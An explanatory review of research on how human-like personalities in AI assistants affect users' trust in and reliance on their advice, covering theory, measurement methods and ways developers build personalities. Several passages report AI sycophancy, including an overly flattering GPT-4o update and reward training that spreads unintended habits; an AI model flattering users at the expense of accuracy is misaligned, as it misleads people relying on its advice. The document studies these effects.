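# Human-Like Personality in AI Assistants and Its Effect on Trust in Their Advice

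## What a human-like personality is and what it means to trust advice

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language, and its makers often give it human features such as a name, a face, a voice or a friendly manner. For an experiment on financial advice, reported in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) built two chatbots that gave the same recommendation on where to invest savings. One was called "bot#156", showed a picture of a computer, and presented the advice as a procedure in distant, analytical language. The other was called "David", showed a photograph of a person, made small talk and gave the advice in a friendly voice.

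The investment is equally good or bad either way, but David may seem more human, and people may like David more, trust David more, or be quicker to hand over their money. These are four different outcomes, and a study that finds one has not necessarily found the others. Much of the research concerns *recommendation agents*, software that asks about a user's needs and suggests products or other options, and *robo-advisers*, software that gives investment advice. Most newer assistants run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a huge body of text to produce its own fluent replies.

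### Cues, perceptions and personalities

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or a character, to something that is not human. A *human-like cue* is a design feature that encourages users to do this. In a review of writing on the ethics of human-like chatbots, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) give as examples first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", emojis, names, voices and avatars. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a common scheme that sorts cues into identity cues (a name, a gender), verbal cues (small talk, politeness, self-disclosure) and nonverbal cues. In a text chat, a nonverbal cue can be as slight as a typing indicator or a pause before the reply.

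*Perceived human-likeness* is how human a user reports the assistant to be. It differs from the number of human-like cues the assistant has, though writers sometimes call a chatbot "highly anthropomorphic" when they only mean that it has many cues. Reani and colleagues point out that two people can look at the identical screen and come away with different impressions. Perceived human-likeness can also rise without much change in users' other impressions of the assistant. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, in which users found the most human-like version of a chatbot more humanlike than the plainest version, but not significantly more competent or intelligent.

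An *assistant personality* is a stable pattern of tone and behaviour that users read as character traits. A single joke is only a cue, but if an assistant jokes in every conversation, whatever the subject, users will say it has a sense of humour. An assistant probably cannot avoid having a personality, because conversation is itself a human activity. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* (2022) counts interactive language among the strongest social cues. Even the clipped manner of bot#156 reads as a character, though a drier one.

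Psychologists usually describe human personality with the *Big Five*, five dimensions on which everybody falls somewhere between two ends. When we apply these dimensions to an assistant, they describe its text and imply nothing about an inner life. The sentences below show how an assistant might recommend the same index fund (a fund that tracks the whole market) from either end of each dimension.

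| Dimension | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (curiosity, taste for the new) | "The index fund is one answer. Shall we look at a few less usual mixes as well?" | "Take the index fund. It's the standard choice." |
| Conscientiousness (care, order) | "I compared the fees on all three funds first. The index fund costs least; here are the figures." | "Probably the index fund. The fees are all about the same, I think." |
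| Extraversion (energy, sociability) | "Great, let's get those savings working! The index fund is my pick!" | "Recommendation: index fund." |
| Agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) | "That's a very sensible worry. Would the index fund feel comfortable to you?" | "No. Your plan is worse than the index fund." |
| Neuroticism (worry, unstable mood) | "The index fund, I suppose, but I keep thinking about what a crash would do." | "Markets will fall at some point. The index fund still suits a twenty-year plan." |

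A little text is enough to make a computer seem to have a personality. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, cite work in which the difference between a dominant and a submissive computer was phrasing such as "You should definitely do this" versus "Perhaps you should do this".

A coarser scheme has only two dimensions. People judge others by *warmth* (good intentions) and *competence* (ability). "I know this is a stressful decision, so let's take it slowly" signals warmth, and "This fund's fees are 0.1 percent a year against 1.2 for yours" signals competence. "Here is your result" signals little of either. A style that increases one can reduce the other. Reani and colleagues note earlier findings that informal language can make an adviser look friendlier but less professional. In finance, a machine-like style may well look like expertise. So a designer who makes David friendlier cannot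 assume that David will also seem more competent.

### Why people respond socially to machines

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. It worked largely by turning users' statements into questions. If a user typed that they were unhappy, for example, it might ask whether coming here would help. People began to credit the program with understanding, even some who knew how it worked, and the tendency to read understanding or empathy into a program's output is now called the *ELIZA effect*. The effect suggests that crude conversational techniques are enough to create this impression, and that explaining how a program works won't reliably dispel it. But the term describes the tendency more than it explains it, and gives no reason to expect a stronger effect in one user than in another.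 Some users may also have been less convinced than they seemed. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many avoided questions that would make ELIZA talk nonsense, which looks more like playing along than being fooled.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed a mechanism called *computers are social actors*. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of experiments and argued that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". They used "mindlessly" in the psychologist Ellen Langer's technical sense, in which a familiar context triggers a habitual script and the person stops noticing details that don't fit. A computer that uses words, responds to its user and does a job normally done by people, such as tutor or adviser, triggers the script for dealing with people. The user need not believe anything about the computer's mind,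 so Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism, in the sense of a sincere belief, as an explanation of their results.

Reeves and Nass (1996) held that everyone's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural". If this social response is automatic, expert users should show it too, tired or distracted users should show it at least as much as alert ones, and it should not fade as computers become familiar.

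A recent replication did not support that last prediction. The best-known experiment in this line, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to each other. People tend to give kinder answers to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. A computer presented participants with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some participants rated the tutor on that same computer, others on an identical computer in another room. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, gives the original average ratings as 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with 10 people in each group. Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7.

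Heyselaar concludes that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as the novelty wears off. That is possible, but the 1994 difference may have been partly luck, since each group had only ten people. Participants today may also assume, as Heyselaar grants, that networked computers share whatever people type, in which case they could have been polite in both rooms. The tutor was also deliberately bare, with no face or voice, and its text referred to "this computer" and never to "I", so the failed replication is weak evidence about David. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots because they are still new and send richer social signals than desktop computers did. That is a reasonable guess.

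Even when people respond socially to a machine, they may do so less than they would with a person. In a laboratory experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), participants had a typed conversation with a program that gave scripted replies. Those who believed a person in the next room was answering showed many more relationship-building behaviours than those who did not.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, started from the opposite observation, that people anthropomorphise a great deal on some occasions and hardly at all on others. Their *three-factor theory* traces the variation to three causes:

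- **Available knowledge about humans** ("elicited agent knowledge"). People know human beings better than they know any machine, and they use that knowledge when it comes readily to mind and seems to fit. A name and a photograph should therefore increase anthropomorphism.
- **The need to predict** ("effectance motivation"). People want to understand and manage what is around them, and treating a puzzling thing as if it had intentions gives them a handle on it. An erratic assistant should seem more human than a regular one.
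- **The need for company** ("sociality motivation"). People who lack connection to others should find more humanity in a machine than people with plenty of it.

*Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reports five studies on whether the need to predict a nonhuman agent's behaviour leads people to anthropomorphise it. People anthropomorphised an agent more when the researchers made it seem less predictable. LLMs seem likely to have this effect, since they may answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

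The two accounts differ on whether the response depends on the person. If people apply social rules mindlessly, David should get much the same reaction from everybody. If the three-factor theory is right, a lonely or baffled user should see David as more human than a contented user who knows how chatbots work. People form different impressions of identical screens, which favours the three-factor theory, at least for what they report. But people would deny a mindless reaction on a questionnaire, so it might show only in what they do. Lombard and Xu (2021) treat mindless and mindful anthropomorphism as complementary mechanisms, which seems sensible until a study can separate the two cleanly.

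Both accounts concern causes. The feeling that may result is called *social presence*, the sense of dealing with another social being. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) therefore distinguishes social presence from the "computers are social actors" account and treats it as a step between the cues and trust in health information.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

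Lee and See's definitions of trust and reliance apply to chatbots, although they were written with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. They define *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour, which here means acting on the assistant's advice, whether or not the person says they trust it. In their account, beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the agent, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

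How much people trust an adviser can differ from how much they rely on its advice. Someone may trust David completely but leave the money where it is because it sits in a locked account until spring. Someone else may distrust bot#156 but follow its tip anyway, having no time to check it and no other adviser to ask. In the studies that Lee and See review, operators who were confident in their own skill and doubtful of the machine tended to keep control themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that people may rely on a system too much by mistake, or because they would rather not be responsible for the decision. Trust is still relevant to reliance, but a trust rating is weak evidence of what people will do with their savings.

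Trust comes in two kinds. *Cognitive trust*, which some studies call competent trust, is confidence in the assistant's ability and reliability. *Affective trust*, or emotional trust, is confidence that rests on feelings of care and goodwill. The two correspond roughly to competence and warmth, and less neatly to the grounds for trust that Lee and See list: how well a system performs (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it to do (purpose). Performance and process bear on cognitive trust, while purpose is closest to goodwill. A friend's kindness over the years is decent evidence that the friend means well, but a chatbot's kind tone is easy for its maker to produce and reveals little about whether the maker earns a commission on the fund it recommends.

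*Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong, or following advice more than its quality warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behaviour rather than a feeling, so a user who claims to be very sceptical can still over-rely. A person can meet the first part of this definition without meeting the second. Someone who follows an adviser with an excellent record will sometimes follow a mistake, which may be bad luck rather than bad judgement.

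### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do, *overtrust* when it exceeds that, and *distrust* when it falls short. Both overtrust and distrust do damage. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

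A hypothetical example shows how the same increase in trust can help or harm a user, depending on how often the advice is right. Suppose a user would choose correctly 70 percent of the time unaided, and a friendlier personality raises the share of decisions in which the user follows the assistant from 40 to 80 percent. Suppose also that the user follows good and bad advice equally often. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, the user's correct decisions rise from 78 to 86 percent. If it is right only half the time, they fall from 62 to 54 percent.

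A user who followed the good advice and ignored the bad would do better than either figure. Lee and See describe a related ability, *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A pleasant manner that is the same in every answer doesn't help the user tell good advice from bad. Lee and See recommended that designers "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and they singled out synthetic conversational partners for careful evaluation because human characteristics can raise false expectations.

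### Two routes from personality to decision

So far the advice has stayed the same while its presentation changed. Personality can affect decisions in this way because people receive the same recommendation differently when it comes from David. The designer's cues affect how human the assistant seems, which affects how much people trust it. Trust then affects how much they rely on its advice, though imperfectly, as described above.

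A personality can also change the advice. In the table's two agreeableness sentences, the agreeable assistant calls the user's worry sensible and asks what would feel comfortable, while the disagreeable one tells the user that the plan is worse, so they differ in substance as well as tone. An LLM writes tone and content together, so making it warmer may also make it contradict people less. *Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues list both human-like language and sycophancy among the features of language models that contribute to over-reliance. The two can act at once, with the friendlier assistant giving worse advice to a user who is more willing to take it.

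Which route is at work depends partly on the study's design. If researchers write the recommendation in advance and vary only the assistant's name, face and manner, any change in decisions must come from how people received the advice. If a live model writes the replies, the warm and cold versions may recommend different things, so a difference in decisions could come from either route until someone compares the advice.

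## How trust and the following of advice are measured

In the investment experiment by Reani and colleagues, participants chatted with an assistant: David, bot#156 or one of six mixtures of the two. They then rated how human the assistant seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its recommendation looked. The questionnaire did not cover whether they would invest. Researchers can use these ratings to learn what participants thought of the assistant, but they have to record decisions to learn whether people follow its advice.

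### Questionnaires

A popular questionnaire for perceived human-likeness is *Godspeed*, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues developed for robots. Each item is a pair of opposite words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike", and the respondent marks a point between them. Reani and colleagues used four items with seven points each. Other Godspeed scales cover likeability ("unfriendly" to "friendly") and perceived intelligence ("incompetent" to "competent"). Rahman, Cowan and Desai used both of these scales in an experiment on stock-picking advice (*Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026).

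To measure something close to cognitive trust, Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 7 how well words such as "reliable" and "capable" described the assistant. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured affective trust by asking participants how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements adapted from an older study of recommendation agents, such as "I feel secure about relying on this assistant for my decision".

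The name of a scale doesn't always match what its items measure. Yazan and colleagues also measured "competent trust" with three statements: that the assistant gives unbiased information, is honest, and has integrity. None of them mentions skill or accuracy, so a high score may mean that people thought the assistant was honest, regardless of what they thought of its ability.

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, point out that researchers have mostly borrowed their trust scales from studies of human relationships, and that they disagree about which qualities belong to affective trust and which to cognitive trust. One team counted benevolence and integrity as affective, and another counted them as cognitive. Shang and colleagues therefore built a scale for AI. They had 151 people read short descriptions of assistants and rate them on 33 word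 pairs, then removed six pairs that did not fit clearly under either kind of trust. The six included "malicious–benevolent" and "insincere–sincere", even though affective trust is supposed to be about goodwill.

Across the original 33 pairs, the two kinds of trust had a correlation of 0.78, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The two scales that Yazan and colleagues used were correlated about as strongly, while those of Reani and colleagues correlated at only 0.45. So a finding that a friendly manner raised one kind of trust but not the other may depend heavily on the choice of scale. When the two kinds of trust are strongly correlated, it is also hard to separate their effects in a statistical model. This may partly explain why, in Yazan and colleagues' data, competent trust was associated with more persuasion and emotional trust with less.

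### Decide, hear the advice, decide again

Researchers mostly measure reliance with the *judge-adviser design*. The user (the judge) makes a decision alone, receives advice, and then decides again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them had people decide more than once in this way.

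Researchers record the first decision to rule out coincidence. If a user ends up buying the fund that David recommended, David may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted that fund all along. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that when the first decision already matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance from the final one.

For numerical decisions, the standard measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that the user travels:

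weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a user moves from an initial estimate toward the advice. If a user plans to save 200 dollars a month, the assistant advises 300, and the user settles on 260, the weight is (260 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.6. A user who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it entirely scores 1, and one who moves away from it gets a negative score. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, and it can be misleadingly large when the two are close. If the assistant had advised 202 and the user had settled on 210, the weight would be 5, even though the user changed the amount by only 10 dollars. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may come from users who all moved halfway or from a group in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

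In a yes-or-no choice, people can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count how many switch to it. The *switch fraction* is the share of people who change their decision to match the advice, out of those who at first disagreed with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it alongside the *agreement fraction*, the share of all final decisions that match the advice. Suppose an assistant advises 100 people to buy a fund. Seventy had already decided to buy, and 12 of the other 30 change their minds. The agreement fraction is 82 percent, mostly because of the 70 who had already decided to buy. The switch fraction is 12 out of 30, or 40 percent, and better measures the assistant's influence.

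Researchers sometimes have to judge what counts as following advice. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants decided whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, but it never told anyone to reject the budget. The researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following the assistant's advice. This seems fair, though it is a looser standard than requiring participants to follow an explicit recommendation.

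Some people would change their minds on a second look even without advice, so a single switch fraction somewhat overstates the assistant's influence. The difference between two randomly assigned versions of an assistant is safer evidence. Raees and Papangelis also note that most studies measure one-off interactions. This limit matters particularly for personality, which users come to know over time. If David's manner wins people over in the third week, a one-session experiment will miss it.

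### Movement in a ranking

Many real choices, such as rankings, can't be expressed as a single number or a yes or no. Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discuss them with an assistant that argued for its own ranking, and then rank them again. They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each stock would have to move to turn one into the other, a sum called the *Spearman footrule*.

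Suppose the assistant's ranking is A, B, C. The user starts with C, B, A and ends with B, A, C.

| Stock | Assistant's position | User's position before | Places apart | User's position after | Places apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total distance | | | 4 | | 2 |

The user's distance from the assistant fell from 4 to 2, a movement of 2. Dividing this movement by the initial distance gives 0.5, which means the user closed half the gap. This figure is the equivalent of the weight of advice for rankings.

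A user can change their ranking by more than they move toward the advice. Between this user's two rankings the stocks moved four places in total, but the second ranking was only two places closer to the assistant's. The measure also cannot show movement toward the advice by someone who agrees with it from the start, as 35 of the 240 participants did. It is also coarse, because with three stocks the distance can only be 0, 2 or 4, so a user may become much keener on a stock without the ranking changing. Rahman and colleagues therefore also had participants rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each stock.

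As a precaution, the assistant argued for each of the six possible rankings equally often, whatever the user had chosen. If every user had simply liked stock A more on a second reading, that change would have moved some users closer to the assistant's ranking and others further from it.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

All these measures show how much people follow advice, but not whether they should have followed it. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can assess this by looking at decisions in which either the user's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. The invented figures below cover 60 such decisions with each of two assistants that give identical advice.

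| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened | With bot#156 | With David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 20 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 14 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 6 | 12 |

Two scores summarize this, both defined in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). *Relative AI reliance* is the share of good advice that users accepted after a wrong first answer. It rises from 20 out of 40 with bot#156 to 30 out of 40 with David. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of bad advice that users resisted after a right first answer. It falls from 14 out of 20 to 8 out of 20.

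David's users finish with more correct answers (38 versus 34), although they accept twice as much bad advice. They score higher because they follow more advice of both kinds and most of the advice in this example was good, not because they are better at telling good advice from bad. A study that reported only accuracy would show the improvement but miss the increase in bad advice accepted.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that added written explanations to an AI system's advice. The explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent of the time with them. That difference could easily be chance, so there was no sign that the explanations helped people spot errors.

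Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Raees and Papangelis divide over-reliant decisions by all disagreements, which would give David 12 out of 60, or 20 percent. Dividing by only the cases with wrong advice gives 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Researchers also differ on how to classify a user who was wrong at first, received wrong advice and stayed wrong. An older convention counts this as over-reliance, but the newer scores exclude it because the user may not have relied on the advice.

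A deeper objection to scoring decisions one by one is that the best policy can score badly. If an assistant is right more often than the user, and the user cannot spot its errors, the user does best to follow it every time, yet this would earn a relative self-reliance score of zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation, and instead compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. This comparison separates two kinds of loss, one from following advice too often or too rarely and one from failing to tell when the advice is good. A warm manner may well affect only the first, so separating them is particularly useful in studies of personality.

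### When several answers are defensible

Every row of the table depends on somebody marking the advice right or wrong, which nobody can do for a great deal of advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and Raees and Papangelis say the same of much that generative AI produces. Rahman and colleagues chose their three stocks so that a sensible investor could defend ranking them in any order, depending on how they weighed growth against risk. Participants were therefore not wrong to adopt the assistant's ranking or to keep their own, so neither over-reliance nor under-reliance can be scored. Waiting to see which stock did best would not help much, since a good choice can turn out badly.

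Weight of advice, switch fraction and rank distance can still be used when no correct answer is known, because they compare a decision only with the advice. They can show that an assistant influenced people. Judging whether it influenced them too much requires another standard, perhaps whether the final choice fits the priorities the person stated beforehand.

### When trust stays flat and decisions change

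Two versions of an assistant can receive the same trust ratings but differ in how much they influence users. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when the assistant tied its arguments to users' own circumstances, their rankings moved further toward its recommendation, but their trust in it did not detectably change. A trust rating is an overall judgment of the assistant, and people can find a particular argument persuasive without thinking better of whoever made it.

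A "flat" result, in which a study detects no difference in trust, does not show that there is none. A further test by Rahman and colleagues indicated that any difference was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). That rules out a large change in trust but not a small one.

Ratings give some indication of behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings therefore account for about 18 percent (0.425 squared) of the variation in behaviour. Because the correlation compares different people, it does not show that a design that raises ratings will also lead people to follow more advice.

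### When human-likeness and trust rise together

Reani and colleagues assigned eight versions of an adviser at random and found that the versions did not differ significantly in cognitive or affective trust. People who saw their adviser as more human did trust it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust, but these correlations do not show that making an assistant more human-like makes people trust it.

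The adviser's name, photograph and style of conversation were randomly assigned, which allows conclusions about their effects. How human each participant found the adviser was not randomly assigned, so its link with trust may not be causal. Someone who came to trust the adviser for its sensible advice may have rated it as more human afterwards. Other people may give high ratings to everything, especially when they rate human-likeness and trust minutes apart in one questionnaire. Participants who thought themselves knowledgeable about finance, for instance, tended to give higher ratings for both. Reani and colleagues had measured this and could adjust for it, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured.

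The paper suggests that the cues work indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems. The experiment detected no effect on trust, but this does not refute that explanation. On a seven-point scale, the fully human-like version scored about 0.57 points higher on perceived human-likeness than the fully machine-like one. Each additional point of perceived human-likeness was associated with about 0.40 points more affective trust. If that link were entirely causal, the human-like version should have raised affective trust by roughly 0.23 points. With about 157 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small, so the data are compatible with either a small effect of the design on trust or none.

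The timing of measurement causes a similar problem when a study links trust to decisions. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after participants had made their final choice, and they acknowledge that this cannot show that trust was the mechanism. A person who has just sided with an assistant against the experts has a reason to call it honest. Measuring trust before the final choice would avoid this problem, but the questions might make people more careful about whom they believe.

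## How an assistant is given a personality

Developers can give an assistant a personality by changing what appears around its replies, by instructing the model to write in a certain way, or by altering the model itself. Adding a photograph to an investment assistant does not change its advice, but anything that changes how a model writes may also change what it recommends.

### Names, faces and voices

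Interface features are the easiest to add because they don't require changing the program that writes the replies. Voice seems to convey personality particularly well. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) describes early experiments in which extraverted users preferred an extraverted computer voice, but showed a weaker preference for extraverted text.

Before LLMs became common, designers who wanted a text assistant to have a personality wrote its lines by hand. Sarah Völkel and colleagues scripted an extraverted, an introverted and a neutral chatbot that gave identical information but differed in length and in their use of emojis, exclamation marks and self-disclosure. Scripts give designers control over every word, but the chatbot can only handle conversations they foresaw.

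LLMs use human-like wording even when nobody asks for it, because they learned from human writing. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts ChatGPT's replies into 17 human-like behaviours, including apology ("I apologize for the confusion") and cheerfulness ("Glad you enjoyed it!"). Some of the prompts were written to draw out such language, and all the replies came from older models, so the list doesn't show how common each behaviour is today.

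### Writing a personality into the prompt

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. It doesn't change the model, so a developer can change the assistant's personality by editing a paragraph. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers, includes an "Efficient" prompt with the line "Do not add opinions, emotional language, emojis, greetings, or closing remarks".

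Some developers describe a character with a life story. Rahman and Desai avoided this because models tend to fall back on stereotypes when playing such characters. They wrote a set of instructions called *Trait Modulation Keys* for a chatbot that helped 150 people plan a day in New York. The developer sets each Big Five trait to low, medium or high, and each setting adds two passages to the prompt. The *Personality Key* describes the character. For high agreeableness, it starts "You are trustful, kind, considerate, and warm." The *Style Cues Key* lists writing habits that earlier research has linked to the trait. Rahman and Desai included it because a model that shows a trait clearly on a questionnaire may barely show it in other writing.

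Rahman and colleagues reused the Keys in their stock-ranking experiment. The table compares instructions for two traits at their high setting.

| Feature | High agreeableness | High extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Reply length | No direct instruction, though thanks and closing encouragement add words | "Talkative" |
| Punctuation | A single exclamation mark, for encouragement | Exclamation marks for enthusiasm |
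| Hedging | Softeners before suggestions; "could" and "might" in place of absolute statements | "Bold" and "assertive" |
| Emojis | Text emoticons, used sparingly | Emojis or interjections |

An adviser following the agreeable instructions might write: "Thanks for asking! You might consider the index fund. Hope that helps :)". "You might consider the index fund" sounds less certain than "Buy the index fund", so a reader could reasonably take it as weaker advice, even if the evidence is the same. The instructions also have the assistant ask permission before correcting the user. If a developer also sets a high level for a trait that calls for assertiveness, the prompt describes an adviser that is both hedging and assertive, and the model has to combine the two somehow.

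To check the method, Rahman and Desai ran all 243 combinations of trait levels on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave the model a 20-item Big Five questionnaire under each. In 92.3 percent of the 1,215 trait settings, the score landed in the intended third of the scale. All 93 misses were traits set to medium, about 23 percent of the medium settings. This is good control, but the test is close to circular because a model told to be "kind" and "considerate" will naturally agree with questionnaire items about kindness.

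Conversations are a harder test. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a trait in the prompt clearly increased openness and neuroticism in dialogues, but had less effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Agreeableness may have had little room to rise, since GPT-4o scored the maximum on it in all 30 of Rahman and Desai's runs without the Keys. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch found that the same personality prompts produced different language and behaviour in ice-breaking, negotiation, group decision and empathy tasks. A developer who has tested David only on small talk therefore doesn't know how David will discuss a pension.

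### The settings in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can choose a default personality or one of six alternatives from a menu. OpenAI publishes sample replies from each. The table shows part of each reply to a user who writes that someone read their message an hour ago, then asks "Am I overthinking this?"

| Setting | Style | From the sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | "It's totally normal to start spiraling a bit" |
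| Professional | Formal and precise | "Short answer: yes, you're probably overthinking it." |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty | "Probably. But that's not a moral failing" |
| Candid | Direct and encouraging | "An hour of silence means nothing about you." |
| Quirky | Playful and imaginative | "A single hour of someone not replying means roughly… nothing." |
| Efficient | Concise and plain | "Without more data you cannot conclude anything." |
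| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry | "They might be busy, distracted" |

The Professional and Efficient replies differ slightly in substance, although OpenAI says that a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates and does not change its abilities or safety rules. In the Professional reply, ChatGPT tells the user that they are probably overthinking, while in the Efficient one it says there is too little evidence to conclude anything. The "Fact-Based" personality in OpenAI's developer guide even includes an instruction not to agree with claims that conflict with evidence.

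Users can also ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm and emoji through controls that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2025. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* links the controls to complaints that GPT-5 was less friendly than GPT-4o, which it replaced in August 2025. According to Lambert's *Lecture 13*, the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users within about a day. The controls were still available in October 2026, although Komando thinks most people have never opened them (*These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, 2026).

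Two people who choose "Friendly" may still get assistants that behave differently, because users can write custom instructions and ChatGPT can remember their preferences from earlier chats. A remembered preference for serious answers can override the chosen style. The style also doesn't automatically carry over to emails or code that ChatGPT writes.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT's default style as clear and neutral. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) encourages people to treat ChatGPT less like a search box and more like a collaborator. The developer guide claims that a well-chosen personality makes a system more predictable and trustworthy, and supports this with sample outputs rather than measurements.

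### Training on examples and ratings

A personality set by a prompt may fade over a long conversation. Developers can establish one more firmly by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on example conversations. This adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, until it writes in the chosen style without instructions. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 dialogues for such training, based on how people express their personalities in language. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), fine-tuning instils traits better than prompting alone.

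Fine-tuning takes more computing than prompting, and researchers often can't do it because they lack access to the weights of commercial models. Rahman and Desai cite a review which found that 130 of 153 papers on LLMs from a leading conference on human-computer interaction used OpenAI's closed GPT models. Experiments on personality therefore mostly study characters created by prompting, whereas the default manner the public encounters depends a great deal on training.

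Much of that training uses human ratings. People compare pairs of replies, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the LLM so that the reward model scores its replies higher. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate replies 55 times out of 100, perhaps without noticing. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model will learn this preference and the LLM will become more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. Training a model for warmth can also make it less accurate.

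Rewards can also teach unintended habits. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and during training OpenAI rewarded the model for replies in that style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward happened to favour replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Nerdy replies were 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, roughly 80 times the rate in other replies. During training, goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further because later training reused text that the model had written. The company retired the personality in March 2026, but the next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training and had the habit too. A slight rise in agreement with the user could spread in the same way, and would be much harder to notice than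 goblins.

### Adjusting a model's internal activations

While an LLM writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can record these during warm replies and during cold ones, average each set, and subtract the cold average from the warm one. The result, *v*, is a direction that roughly corresponds to warmth. In later conversations they add some multiple of it to the model's activations, *h*:

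new *h* = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets how strongly *v* is applied, and a negative α makes the replies colder. In a toy model with only two activations, suppose the averages are (0.8, 0.3) for warm replies and (0.2, 0.1) for cold ones. Then *v* is the difference, (0.6, 0.2). If the current activations are (0.4, 0.5) and α is 0.5, adding α*v* gives (0.7, 0.6).

This lets developers adjust the strength of a trait continuously without a prompt or retraining, although a large α can make the text incoherent. The direction also captures any other differences between the two sets of replies. If the warm replies agreed with the user more often, increasing warmth will probably increase agreement too.

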